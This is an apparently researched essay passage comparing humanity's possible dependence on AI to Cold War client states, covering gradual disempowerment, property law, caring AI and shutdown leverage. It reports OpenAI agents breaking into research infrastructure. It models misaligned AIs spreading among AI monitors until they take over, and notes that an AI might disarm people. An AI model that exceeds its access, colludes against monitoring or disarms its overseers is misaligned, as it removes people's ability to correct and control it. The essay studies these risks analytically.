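Chips may not be the only source of income that lets a government or company neglect people. Mohseni cites the political scientist Michael Ross, who studied oil and democracy and found that states tend to be less accountable when they depend little on their citizens' taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue much more broadly that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, for instance, and a company needs workers.

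Once machines can outcompete people at these jobs, institutions can grow without making people better off. People then have less influence to resist further replacement. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

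Pensions are a reason to doubt that governments support people only when they need their labour. Many governments spend heavily on old people who no longer work or fight, partly because old people vote and partly because younger people care about them. But pensions may still depend on human labour, since many pensioners have working relatives whose cooperation governments need. No society has yet shown whether most people can keep their political power when almost none of them are needed to work or fight.

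The change could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still involved in all of it. The high share of work with a human in the loop that Anthropic and OpenAI report would then overstate people's influence.

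Competition speeds up this process, because a company or state that keeps using people may lose to one that doesn't. An end to the rivalry could therefore give institutions more freedom to keep people on, if their leaders wanted to.

### Law, property and contracts

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people don't need to be useful if their property is secure. In a 2009 essay, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees don't expect to offer many skills. They mostly want their new neighbours to respect their property, whether or not those neighbours share their values. The robot economy would be so rich that people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable place in it.

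Hanson's argument depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as they use with people. Taking human property might then make every robot's property less safe, so even robots that cared nothing for people would have a reason to protect human property. If all the AI systems merged into one, it would need no property law for dealing with itself, so this reason would disappear. Human property might therefore be safer among many separate AIs that trade peacefully than among hostile ones or under a single one.

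Separate AIs could still agree on a reliable legal system for themselves and a different one for people. In the nineteenth century, the United States protected its citizens' property while repeatedly breaking treaties with Native American nations and taking their land.

Mohseni makes the same reply to Hanson as to Salib and Goldstein, that someone would still have to enforce the law once people had lost their leverage. Cold War alliances had a similar weakness, since no court could make the United States keep its promises to South Korea and Taiwan. Both relied on one part of the US government, Congress, to restrain another.

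The form of the property also matters. If AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, a fixed pension could lose its value, as Egypt's fixed grant did. Shares in the companies that own the AI systems might grow with the economy. But many people have no shares and little land, so a law that only protects existing property wouldn't help them.

### Care for humans

An AI might treat people well because it cares about them. Mohseni cites the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell for alternatives to relying on human usefulness. Hinton argues that AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and so let people correct them.

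Israel's lobby is the nearest Cold War counterpart, because it protected a client for reasons other than its usefulness to Washington. But the lobby worked through elections, which an AI doesn't face. The likeness is closer if AI remains a tool, since the people who control it may have to answer to voters, customers, employees or shareholders, who could press them to share what AI produces. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that this pressure would be weaker if the people in control no longer needed the public's work or taxes.

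Care within an AI's own goals is more like the American public's sympathy for Israel than like AIPAC. It doesn't require anyone to organise, and it could last without any rivalry. An AI could, however, care about the wrong thing. Training might teach it to care about some measure of human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are, which it could raise without helping them. If α is the weight that the AI gives to this measure, and ψ is how closely the measure follows real welfare (from 0 to 1), the AI bargains as if its alignment were

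αψ / (1 − α + αψ)

With α at 0.9 and ψ at 0.5, this is about 0.82. If ψ falls to 0.1, it is only 0.47. American arms makers supported Egypt's aid in a somewhat similar way, since they wanted the orders and could have lost interest in Egypt if the money had gone elsewhere.

A lobby also has a financial advantage that a caring AI lacks. Israel's supporters persuaded Congress to fund the aid from everyone's taxes, so it didn't make them poorer than their opponents. An AI that gives its own resources to people has less left to grow with. It would also prefer that another AI give instead, because it benefits from seeing people well off whoever helps them. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives only after every AI that cares more has given everything it has.

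Mohseni finds that if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, one AI that cares too little about people is enough to shrink people's share over time until they are no better off than before AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest instead that a single well-aligned AI might be enough to protect people. Mohseni assumes that only growth decides which AIs gain resources, but a caring AI with enough power might be able to restrain the others.

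Monitors could make up for the disadvantage by punishing misaligned AIs, but they may be AIs too. Suppose aligned AIs give people 25% of their resources. Monitors catch 80% of misaligned AIs while these are very rare and confiscate half of what they have, so a misaligned AI expects to lose 40%. As misaligned AIs spread among the monitors, detection gets worse. Mohseni's formula puts the tipping point at

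1 − 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.375

Misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than 37.5% of the population and take over if they make up more. Drawing monitors from outside the population they watch would avoid this, but it becomes harder as the work grows. Mint reports that Anthropic's system for reviewing its agents' past actions flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to people.

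### The ability to impose costs

Israel, Egypt, South Korea and Taiwan did not keep American support by threatening to attack the United States. At most, they could warn of their own weakness, as Egypt could by pointing out that its collapse would endanger the peace with Israel. North Korea is a somewhat closer comparison, since China also had reason to fear an influx of refugees if North Korea collapsed.

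People can currently stop AI systems, at least within a company, but getting the owners to leave valuable chips idle is much harder. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had broken into its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that it used for training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. The computing used for reinforcement learning, one kind of training, fell sharply. In August OpenAI added restrictions on its most capable model, Astra, and within a week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59%. But researchers moved freed capacity to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

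The shutdown also shows that this ability belongs to the people who control the computers, as OpenAI's managers did. Most people could only have asked them to act. A company that depends on its AI for income loses money when it shuts the AI down, so its threat to do so becomes less credible as the AI becomes more useful.

Mohseni recommends that people keep some ability to inflict losses, because it would be their only leverage if AI no longer needed them. That ability would have to grow as fast as AI's output to protect people as well as before.

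An AI would want to avoid losses with or without rivals, but rivalry makes even a small loss dangerous because a competitor could use it to get ahead. An AI in a close contest might therefore make large concessions to avoid one. If the AIs then merged, the same loss would matter much less. People's ability to cause losses can also give an AI a reason to disarm them, as Barnett's argument implies, so preserving that ability is risky.

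### Where the comparison with clients fails

The American government was divided and had to win elections, so a client that had annoyed the president could look for support in Congress, the Pentagon or a factory town in Texas. AI systems might be divided too, particularly if they had different goals, but copies of a single model might agree about almost everything, which would leave people with no allies among them.

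Patrons also could not copy what their clients offered. The United States couldn't build its own Suez Canal in the Middle East or quickly train thousands of Arabic-speaking intelligence officers. AI systems, however, learn largely from records of human work, so people who work with them may be supplying the means to replace themselves. Mohseni gives a biological example of such replacement. Almost all complex cells contain mitochondria, which help supply energy and other essentials, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to make what it had needed from them.

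That also makes a return to favour less likely. Pakistan, the Philippines and North Korea all regained support when their patrons found a new use for them, because they still had their locations and armies. If an AI had learned to do everything that people could do for it, a new emergency would give it no reason to support them again.

Washington and Moscow seldom wanted their clients' land, apart from some bases. Cuba became much poorer when Soviet support ended, but it kept its territory and could still grow food and look for other trading partners. An AI that wanted land and energy for data centres might take what people needed to support themselves, or outbid them for it. Losing its support could then leave people worse off than if they had never dealt with it, a greater danger than most abandoned clients faced.

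People also have an advantage that no Cold War client had, because they design the AI systems that would be their patrons. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to remain subservient however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. If he is right, people could settle the most important terms before any bargaining begins. However, researchers have already seen AI systems act as if pursuing goals their developers did not intend.
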